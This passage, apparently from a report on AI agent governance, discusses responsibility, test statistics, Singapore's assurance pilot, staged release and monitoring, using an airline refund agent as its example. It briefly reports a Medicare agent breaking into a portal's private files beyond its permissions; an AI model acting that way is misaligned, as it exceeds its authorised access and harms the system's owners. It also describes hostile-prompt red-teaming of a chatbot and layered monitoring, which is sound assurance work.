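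The airline can prepare for the same problem on a smaller scale. Its contract should give the vendor a deadline and a named contact for reporting faults, and the airline can time how long a test notice takes to reach the executive in charge. It also needs a way to find the other affected customers. If the search began returning last year's rule on 3 March, the airline could use the stored article versions to list everyone it refused under that rule and pay them without waiting for complaints.

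### Whether autonomy leaves nobody responsible

Nobody told the Medicare agent to break in. Some philosophers argue that autonomous systems create a responsibility gap in such cases, where harm occurs and nobody can fairly answer for it. Andreas Matthias made the argument about machines that learn in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). Applied to an agent, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it.
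2. Nobody can foresee or control the particular action that a learned, autonomous system will take.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for that action.

People usually reply that deployers chose the permissions. The airline could not have predicted that its agent would refuse Haddad on a particular Tuesday, but it could predict that the agent would wrongly refuse someone. If an agent has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of making a serious mistake in each conversation, the chance of a month of 10,000 conversations without one is about 1 in 22,000. The airline knew about this risk when it deployed the agent, and it also decided how much the agent could pay, which articles it could read and how long reviewers had. Premise 2 is therefore true only of the single action. People usually answer for the kinds of risk they take, just as a company that sends out 500 delivery vans answers for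 their crashes without knowing which van will crash.

This reply works well for the refund agent and less well for the Medicare agent. OpenAI gave its agent internet access, but nobody gave it permission to read the portal's private files. OpenAI did choose to run the agent without the usual safeguards where it could reach other people's systems, and that makes it answerable for the break-in, whoever ran the vulnerable portal. How much blame it deserves depends on what it could reasonably have expected in June, before the Hugging Face attack. A developer that took the same risk in October would have a much weaker excuse.

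The reply also depends on the deployer having had a real choice. A two-person hotel that buys a ready-made booking agent may only be able to switch it on or off. The vendor chose the agent's permissions, so it should do the work that goes with them, such as testing updates. The hotel should still answer to its guests, because they dealt with the hotel and it can pursue the vendor more easily than they can.

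Responsibility is harder to assign when agents from several companies interact. Suppose a travel agency's agent asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking, each takes the other's message as proof that the customer agreed, and she loses her seat. Both companies gave their own agents sensible permissions, but neither controlled how the two agents interacted. The companies could settle responsibility in advance by agreeing which of them must obtain the customer's consent. Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework adds multi-agent systems and third-party agents to the risks it covers.

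The customer may still have a remedy when nobody deserves blame. Haddad's claim rests on his contract, and the Product Liability Directive doesn't require negligence. The law can therefore close a gap in liability without settling who is to blame. Some people would find this unsatisfying, because a rich company can treat compensation as a running cost. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, whom Bot Mutiny quotes from the Guardian, made a similar point about fines after the Medicare incident and called for the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable.

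As a middle course, the Australian review recommends that officials explore an offence for a company that develops a model which does harm and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Because the fault would lie in the company's precautions, a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended or foresaw the particular act. It would be hard to decide which steps are reasonable, especially after an accident, when the missing precaution looks obvious. Tests from before the accident would be useful evidence for either side. If the airline's own tests had shown that its reviewers missed most errors at peak times, it could hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen Haddad's refusal.

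## Deciding whether to deploy and monitoring afterwards

After testing its refund agent, the airline has separate figures for how often the agent discloses too much information, breaks the refund policy or keeps a case it should have escalated, and for how often the guards and reviewers miss its errors. Somebody then has to decide whether to deploy the agent, and for which cases.

The simplest way to decide whether to deploy an agent is to compare its average result with a pass mark, but an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose the agent scores 99%, 98%, 97% and 96% on four measures, but withholds itineraries from impostors in only 90% of attempts. Its average is 96%, which beats a pass mark of 95%, even though impostors get a stranger's travel plans in one in ten attempts. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives a medical example. A standard score for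 a summary may give every fact equal weight, but a summary of a colonoscopy that gets the number of polyps wrong may be useless however good the rest is.

The airline can avoid this by setting absolute limits for some failures and judging the others by comparison. An absolute limit is a maximum failure rate that applies no matter how well the agent performs in other areas.

| Result | How the airline judges it |
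|---|---|
| Discloses a booking to someone who failed the identity check | Absolute limit |
| Pays more than $300 without approval | Absolute limit |
| Keeps a case that involves an urgent medical need | Absolute limit |
| Calculates refunds correctly | Against employees and the previous version |
| Grants the refunds that the airline owes | Against employees and the previous version |
| Solves the problem in one contact | Against employees and the previous version |

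The comparisons matter only if the agent meets every absolute limit. If it fails a limit only in some cases, such as group bookings, the airline can release it for the other cases.

If employees disclose an itinerary to the wrong person once in 1,000 calls and the agent does so once in 2,000, rejecting the agent leads to more disclosures. This is a good reason not to reject an agent for missing an absolute limit far stricter than what employees achieve. But the comparison may change under deliberate attack. An impostor who finds a sentence that gets past the agent can use it in hundreds of chats, whereas a trick that fools one employee may fail with the next. The airline should therefore compare the two rates under attack as well as in ordinary use.

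Comparisons with employees also need more cases than people often expect. Suppose employees and the agent each decide the same 400 cases, and graders who don't know which is which find errors in 4% of the employees' decisions and 5% of the agent's. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.9 points lower for the agent to 3.9 points higher. An airline that had agreed in advance to accept an agent up to two points worse couldn't yet approve this one. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus one point would take about 3,300 cases.

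When comparing two versions of the agent, the airline should look at which test cases changed result. A new version that fixes 30 of 500 cases and breaks 12 has a better average, but if three of the 12 are disclosures to impostors, it may exceed an absolute limit.

### How errors get through several layers

The customer experiences only the errors that get past every check. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *g* the share of those errors that the guard misses, and *r* the share of the remaining errors that reviewers miss. The rate at which errors get through is

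*e* × *g* × *r*.

If the agent errs in 5% of cases, the guard misses 20% of those errors, and reviewers miss 30% of the errors the guard missed, then 0.3% of cases (0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30) contain an error that nobody catches. For the airline's 10,000 monthly conversations, that is 30 errors a month.

This result is correct only if the airline measured *g* on errors the agent makes in practice and *r* on errors that get past the guard. If it tested each layer separately with easy errors, both rates could be much too low. Suppose that, of the agent's 500 errors a month, 300 are arithmetic slips and 200 come from an outdated fare rule that the guard also uses and the reviewers' screen also shows.

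| | Slips in arithmetic | Outdated rule | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent makes | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Guard misses | 60 (20%) | 190 (95%) | 250 (50%) |
| Reviewers also miss | 18 (30%) | 132 (69%) | 150 (60%) |

The layers now miss 50% and 60% of the errors that reach them, so 1.5% of cases go wrong, five times the first estimate. A tester who had tried both layers only on arithmetic slips would have measured miss rates of 20% and 30% and predicted 30 errors a month instead of 150. In the earlier Claude Code experiment, people and the automatic check also tended to miss the same commands.

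The airline therefore has to test the layers together. It can collect 100 real errors from about 2,000 test runs, send them through the guard, and put the ones it misses into the reviewers' queue among ordinary cases. In the example above, about 50 would reach the reviewers, who would miss about 30. This tests each layer on the kind of errors that will reach it, without asking reviewers to read all 2,000 runs.

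A layer also helps only with the cases that pass through it. Refunds of up to $300 have no reviewer, so their calculation stops after the guard. At the same rates, errors would get through in 1% of these cases if the guard missed 20% of the errors, and in 2.5% if it missed half.

### What a test without failures can establish

For the worst failures, the airline hopes to see none at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

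(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 failures a month for the refund agent. It takes 3,000 clean runs to lower that limit to ten failures a month and 30,000 to lower it to one.

If a single run out of 300 fails, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. After fixing the fault, the airline needs to test the agent on new cases rather than repeat the same 300, because it has now adjusted the agent to them. Repeated runs of one case also provide less evidence than runs of different cases. If the airline runs 30 cases ten times each and the agent either always passes or always fails a given case, it has only 30 independent results, and the limit is about 10% even if every run passes.

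Catching a failure that occurs in 0.01% of responses with 99.99% confidence requires about 92,000 prompts. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing such a failure is only 63%. Even specialists can get this calculation wrong. In a guest article in the foundation's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing company Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough for 99.99% confidence.

The reported cost of the cloud-computing agent mentioned earlier was six US cents a run. At that rate, 30,000 runs would cost $1,800, but writing 30,000 realistic and different cases would take far more work. For very strict limits, the airline should rely on a guard instead of test runs of the model. If the booking tool returns nothing until the customer passes the identity check, the agent has no itinerary to disclose before then, and an engineer can read and test the guard's code directly.

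The bound also applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose 3% of real conversations concern bookings for unaccompanied children, and the test has none. The 300 clean runs provide no information about that 3%. In the worst case, the agent fails in all of those conversations and in 1% of the rest, so the limit rises to about 4%, or 400 failures a month.

If the test includes every kind of case but in the wrong proportions, the airline can correct the overall error rate by weighting each kind by its share of real conversations. Suppose the agent errs in 1% of single bookings and 10% of group bookings. A test with equal numbers of each gives an error rate of 5.5%, but if only 5% of real conversations concern groups, the real rate is about 1.5%. The airline can take the proportions from past conversations with employees, though customers may ask a chatbot different things. The proportion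 of fraud attempts isn't stable, because their number will grow if one succeeds.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

Companies rarely publish how they test their AI applications. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, tried to collect this knowledge through the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which it launched with IMDA in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 firms that specialise in testing AI. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other jurisdictions. The testers had to examine the finished application, not just its model.

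Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, some only with a limited group. Twelve served employees and five served customers or the public. Only three used a model to direct an agent's workflow, so most applications in the pilot were simpler than the refund agent.

Deployers were most interested in testing for inaccurate answers, breaches of industry rules and harmful content. Testers usually wrote cases for the particular application, because standard benchmarks were of little use except for harmful content. For 13 of the 17 applications, testers found it hard to find or generate suitable test data. Most testers had a few hundred cases, so even if an application had passed them all, its true failure rate could still have been around 1%.

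The AI Verify Foundation recommends choosing risks to fit the application, budgeting for the work of creating test data, testing intermediate steps, and checking LLM judges against people. Changi General Hospital's application, which summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up, shows why intermediate steps matter. The testing firm Softserve compared the final recommendation with an expert's. It also checked the extracted facts and ran them through the decision tree in the medical guideline, so developers could tell whether an error came from misreading the report or misapplying the guideline.

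The pilot doesn't show how safe the applications were, because IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the test results.

One of the customer-facing applications was AskMax, a chatbot that answers travellers' questions for Changi Airport Group, which operates Singapore's airport. The AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes two sets of tests in copies of the live system. PRISM Eval, a Paris firm, sent about 27,000 hostile prompts to see whether the chatbot would help with acts such as fraud or violence. An LLM judge scored each reply from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful help), and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure.

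Guardrails AI simulated about 100 ordinary conversations on each topic and looked for false statements, toxic language and needless refusals. It needed three or four rounds of adjustment before its automatic judges matched the airport's criteria. The case study describes 100 conversations per topic as statistically robust. That is enough to find common faults, but even if all 100 were clean, the failure rate on that topic could still be 3%.

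The airport also found no accepted standard for how well a public chatbot should resist hostile prompts. PRISM Eval could compare AskMax with plain language models, but these lack AskMax's filters and airport data. The airport therefore judged the results by its own expectations. The published case study contains no failure rates, so an airline that wants to set a limit for its refund agent can't copy one from it.

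The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Siew (2025) reports in *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections* that the sandbox added AI agents, data leakage and prompt injection to the risks it focuses on. The AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) gives a total of 30 tested applications by May 2026, and the latest 13 projects included a hiring agent and customer-service chatbots. One of these chatbots came from Fourtitude, which works with public bodies and utilities in Malaysia. Fourtitude and its tester, Dynamo AI, conclude in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI assurance reflections insights and readiness for 2026* (2025) that companies can't copy guardrails from one setting to another.

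In October 2026, IMDA published a starter kit for testing agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a four-step process that includes identifying risks and designing tests.

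### Internal and independent assessment

The pilot required outside testers, but the airline could also test the agent with its own staff, who know the booking system, can read every trajectory and can repeat the tests whenever something changes. But the people who built the agent usually want to release it, so they may leave out awkward cases without meaning to, or stop testing once they get a good result.

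An outside testing firm has less reason to want the agent released, but it does want to be hired again. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) warns deployers that testers may use the sandbox to win paid work. Results stay confidential to the deployer and the tester unless they agree otherwise, and nobody certifies the application. An airline could therefore take part, get poor results and release its agent anyway, and its customers would know only that the agent had been independently tested.

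Deployers also struggle to tell good testers from bad ones. In The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), Alex Leung of the testing company Vulcan says many testers may just run public datasets or generic hostile prompts against a client's system. He argues that a proper test must fit the application's tools and data flows. Vulcan sells such tests, but the earlier evidence on tools and permissions supports his argument.

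Singapore accredits firms that test AI systems. The Straits Times reports that a minister announced the scheme on 18 May 2026, and the AI Verify Foundation named the first accredited firms on the day it launched the scheme. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the scheme and the agent testing guide among three initiatives that IMDA presented on 14 October. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors check a firm's technical skill, finances, track record and capacity. Accreditation lasts 12 months and applies to the tester, not to the systems it tests.

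The foundation also says that an accredited firm's assessment does not cover differences between deployments, risks from connections to other companies' systems, or changes made after the test. These are some of the main risks for the refund agent, because its errors become payments through the booking database and the vendor's search. The deployer remains responsible for these risks.

It makes sense for the airline's staff to run the routine tests and for an outsider to check the results that staff have most reason to overstate, which are those on the absolute limits and the reviewers' detection rate. The outsider should choose its own sample of conversations and keep some test cases secret so that developers can't adjust the agent to them. It should report to the executive who is accountable for the agent, and its fee shouldn't depend on the result.

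### CAGE-1, a scorecard without a trial

A scorecard can help that executive to combine results that have no common unit. CAGE-1, the framework from Sure mentioned earlier, rates a company's agent on 12 dimensions, including authority, policy enforcement, memory, tool safety, human oversight and behaviour when something fails. Each gets a level from 0 to 4:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The control is missing or unknown |
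| 1 | It depends on people doing it by hand |
| 2 | The company has documented it but not consistently automated it |
| 3 | Software enforces it while the agent runs |
| 4 | Software enforces it, and the company monitors it, keeps evidence and can replay decisions |

Before release, an agent should reach level 3 or 4 on every dimension that carries high risk in its job. A strong score on another dimension can't make up for a weak score on one of these. The assessor can then approve the agent, restrict it, send it back for repairs or reject it.

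Sure puts most weight on prebind assurance, his term for proof that the necessary conditions held before an action took effect. In his example, a finance agent prepares a $75,000 payment, but company policy requires extra approval above $50,000. The system should hold the payment and record why. The tester then adds the approval and replays the request, which should now go through. The replay is useful because a system that blocked every payment would pass the first half of the test.

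Nobody has yet shown that CAGE-1 works. The finance case is an invented illustration, and Sure himself assigned both the pre-control and post-control scores. He proposes trying the framework on three to five agents and deliberately introducing faults, but reports no such trial. It is still unknown whether two assessors would give the same agent the same levels, or whether agents with higher levels cause fewer incidents.

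The levels also describe the kind of control, not how often it fails. The NOMOS guard described earlier would probably count as "enforced", yet it missed 19.5% of the forbidden calls in retail. The airline could use the 12 dimensions as a checklist, but it should list measured error rates next to the levels. For human review, a procedure such as READY can provide an error rate.

### Releasing the agent in stages

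However good its tests are, the airline will learn some things only once real customers use the agent. Releasing it in stages limits the harm done while the airline learns them.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the airline can learn | What it still can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Reads real conversations and proposes decisions, but sends and pays nothing | Whether its decisions are right on real cases | How customers would have replied to it |
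| Limited permissions | Talks to customers and looks up bookings, while employees make every payment | Whether it explains, discloses and hands over properly | What happens when nobody checks a payment |
| Small share of traffic | Handles a random 5% of conversations with its full permissions | How its results compare with those of employees | Rare failures |
| Wider release | Handles 20%, then 50%, then all conversations | Rarer failures, and the load on employees | The effects of later changes |

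In shadow running, employees keep control of the conversation, so the agent never has to continue one in which it has made a mistake. Simulated conversations are therefore still needed, even if shadow running goes well. During the small release, the airline should choose the agent's conversations at random. If the agent got only the night shift or the simplest requests, its error rate wouldn't be comparable with the employees'.

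A 5% share means 500 conversations a month. If the agent had a fault that lost $200 in 2% of conversations, the airline would lose $2,000 a month at that share, compared with $40,000 after full release. However, with so few conversations, the airline could miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 100 conversations would almost certainly appear within a month, but one that occurs once in 1,000 would have only a 39% chance of appearing.

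Before each stage, the airline should write down what would make it stop, since a team that has just launched a product will find reasons to continue. For example, one confirmed disclosure to an impostor could end the stage at once, while a rise in wrong refunds might first lead to an investigation.

Stopping requires a rollback, which means returning to an earlier version or switching the agent off. To return to an earlier version, the airline has to have saved its whole configuration, including the search index, instructions, policy articles and guards. In Omar Haddad's case, restoring only the old model would not have ended the wrong refusals.

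If no safe earlier version exists, employees have to take over. The refund agent normally handles 8,800 conversations a month itself, which would take employees 880 hours at six minutes each. The airline should decide in advance who would do this work and practise the switch. A rollback also leaves conversations half finished and does not reverse wrong payments, so somebody has to find the affected customers and settle their cases.

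### How often companies roll agents back

Rollbacks seem to be common. Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure to companies, surveyed 2,527 business decision-makers in ten countries. Its *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports that 62% of their organisations had AI agents in live communication with customers, and that 74% of those that had deployed agents had rolled back or shut one down. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) gives the main causes as exposure of personal data (31%), false statements or damage to the brand (22%), and lack of auditability (16%).

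The 74% is the share of organisations, not agents, that reported a rollback or shutdown. The question was whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure", so a ten-minute pause of one chatbot could count the same as a permanent closure. If each company had released ten agents or versions, each with an independent 13% chance of a rollback, about 74% of the companies would have had at least one. Respondents also disagreed, with 77% of technical leaders but only 69% of business leaders reporting a rollback.

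Companies that called their guardrails fully mature reported more rollbacks, at 81%. Sinch suggests that these companies notice failures that others miss. That is plausible, but they may also have more agents in use, or may have improved their guardrails because of a rollback. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations. The result is still a reason not to treat a rollback as proof of poor management, since a company that never rolls anything back may not be checking for failures.

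ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* notes that Sinch commissioned the survey, and the conclusion suits Sinch's business. Sinch argues that the real problem is communications infrastructure, because satisfaction with infrastructure was the best predictor of success. But the 0.52 correlation it cites is with companies' confidence in their deployments. Confidence is a poor measure of success, since 75% of confident respondents in the same survey had experienced a rollback, about the same share as among other respondents.

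### Changes that require new tests

A test result applies to the configuration the airline tested. The airline therefore needs a list of changes that trigger new tests, including changes its suppliers make.

| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer releases a new version | All complete conversations, and the agent's confidence scores |
| Instructions or harness | A new sentence tells the agent to be more generous | All complete conversations, especially refusals |
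| Policy | The cancellation fee rises to $50 | The answer key, the guard and the reviewers' screen |
| Data or search | The vendor changes how it ranks articles | Search alone, then the conversations that depend on it |
| Tools or permissions | The agent can now change seats | New cases for the action, alone and combined with refunds |
| Guards | An engineer corrects a rule that blocks too much | Permitted and forbidden calls |
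| Reviewers | Each employee gets twice as many cases | The seeded-error test |
| Customers | The airline adds a telephone line or a new language | New cases that match the new customers |

After any change, the airline should test the part that changed and also run a fixed set of complete conversations, because a better search can bring up an article that confuses the agent. It can run a smaller set every night to catch changes that nobody announced. If the agent normally passes 39 of 40 conversations and one night passes only 30, the airline should ask its suppliers what they changed.

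Conditions can change even when no one alters the system. Holidays bring more families, storms bring more cancelled flights, and customers tell each other what gets them a refund. The airline can detect the first two changes by comparing the current mix of cases with the mix in its tests.

### What to monitor

After release, the airline no longer has a correct answer to check each conversation against. It has to infer errors from what happens afterwards, and most of these signals reveal only some of the errors.

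| Signal | What a rise may mean | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat contacts within a week | The agent isn't solving the problem | Customers who give up |
| Decisions that employees reverse | The agent refuses refunds that it should grant | Customers who never appeal, and overpayments |
| Complaints | The agent misleads people or traps them in the chat | Customers who don't know they got a wrong answer |
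| Guard blocks | The agent attempts more forbidden actions, or the guard has a fault | Harm that no rule covers |
| Escalations | Cases are harder, or the agent has become less certain | Cases it should have passed on but kept |

Suppose the agent makes 200 wrong decisions a month, 100 of them overpayments and 100 wrong refusals. Customers who received too much money don't complain. If 20 of the customers who were wrongly refused file appeals and employees reverse 15 of those decisions, the monthly report shows only 15 of the 200 errors. If the airline makes appeals harder, the reported number falls even though the agent is no better.

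A random audit corrects for this. If employees check 300 random conversations, they can expect to find about six of these errors. Finding six would give an estimate of 200 a month, with a 95% interval from about 70 to 430. The audit is too small to find rare disasters, so the airline should also review every conversation that triggers a serious warning, such as a payment without an earlier identity check. It should report the two samples separately, because conversations selected for their warnings don't represent the rest.

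The airline also needs to know how much a signal varies by chance. A week has about 2,300 conversations. If 8% of customers normally return with the same problem, the weekly count will average 184 and usually fall between about 158 and 210. The airline would therefore have reason to act on a count of 240, but not on 195. A serious fault that affects only a small group may not show up in the total. If the agent starts refusing every bereavement request and there are only ten a week, the overall count will hardly change, so the airline should track such cases separately.

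Each alarm needs a named person who can switch the agent off, including at night. When the airline confirms a failure, it should add the case to the tests for the next version. The airline also needs a supply of new cases that developers haven't seen, because an agent can pass every test based on past failures and still fail in a new way.
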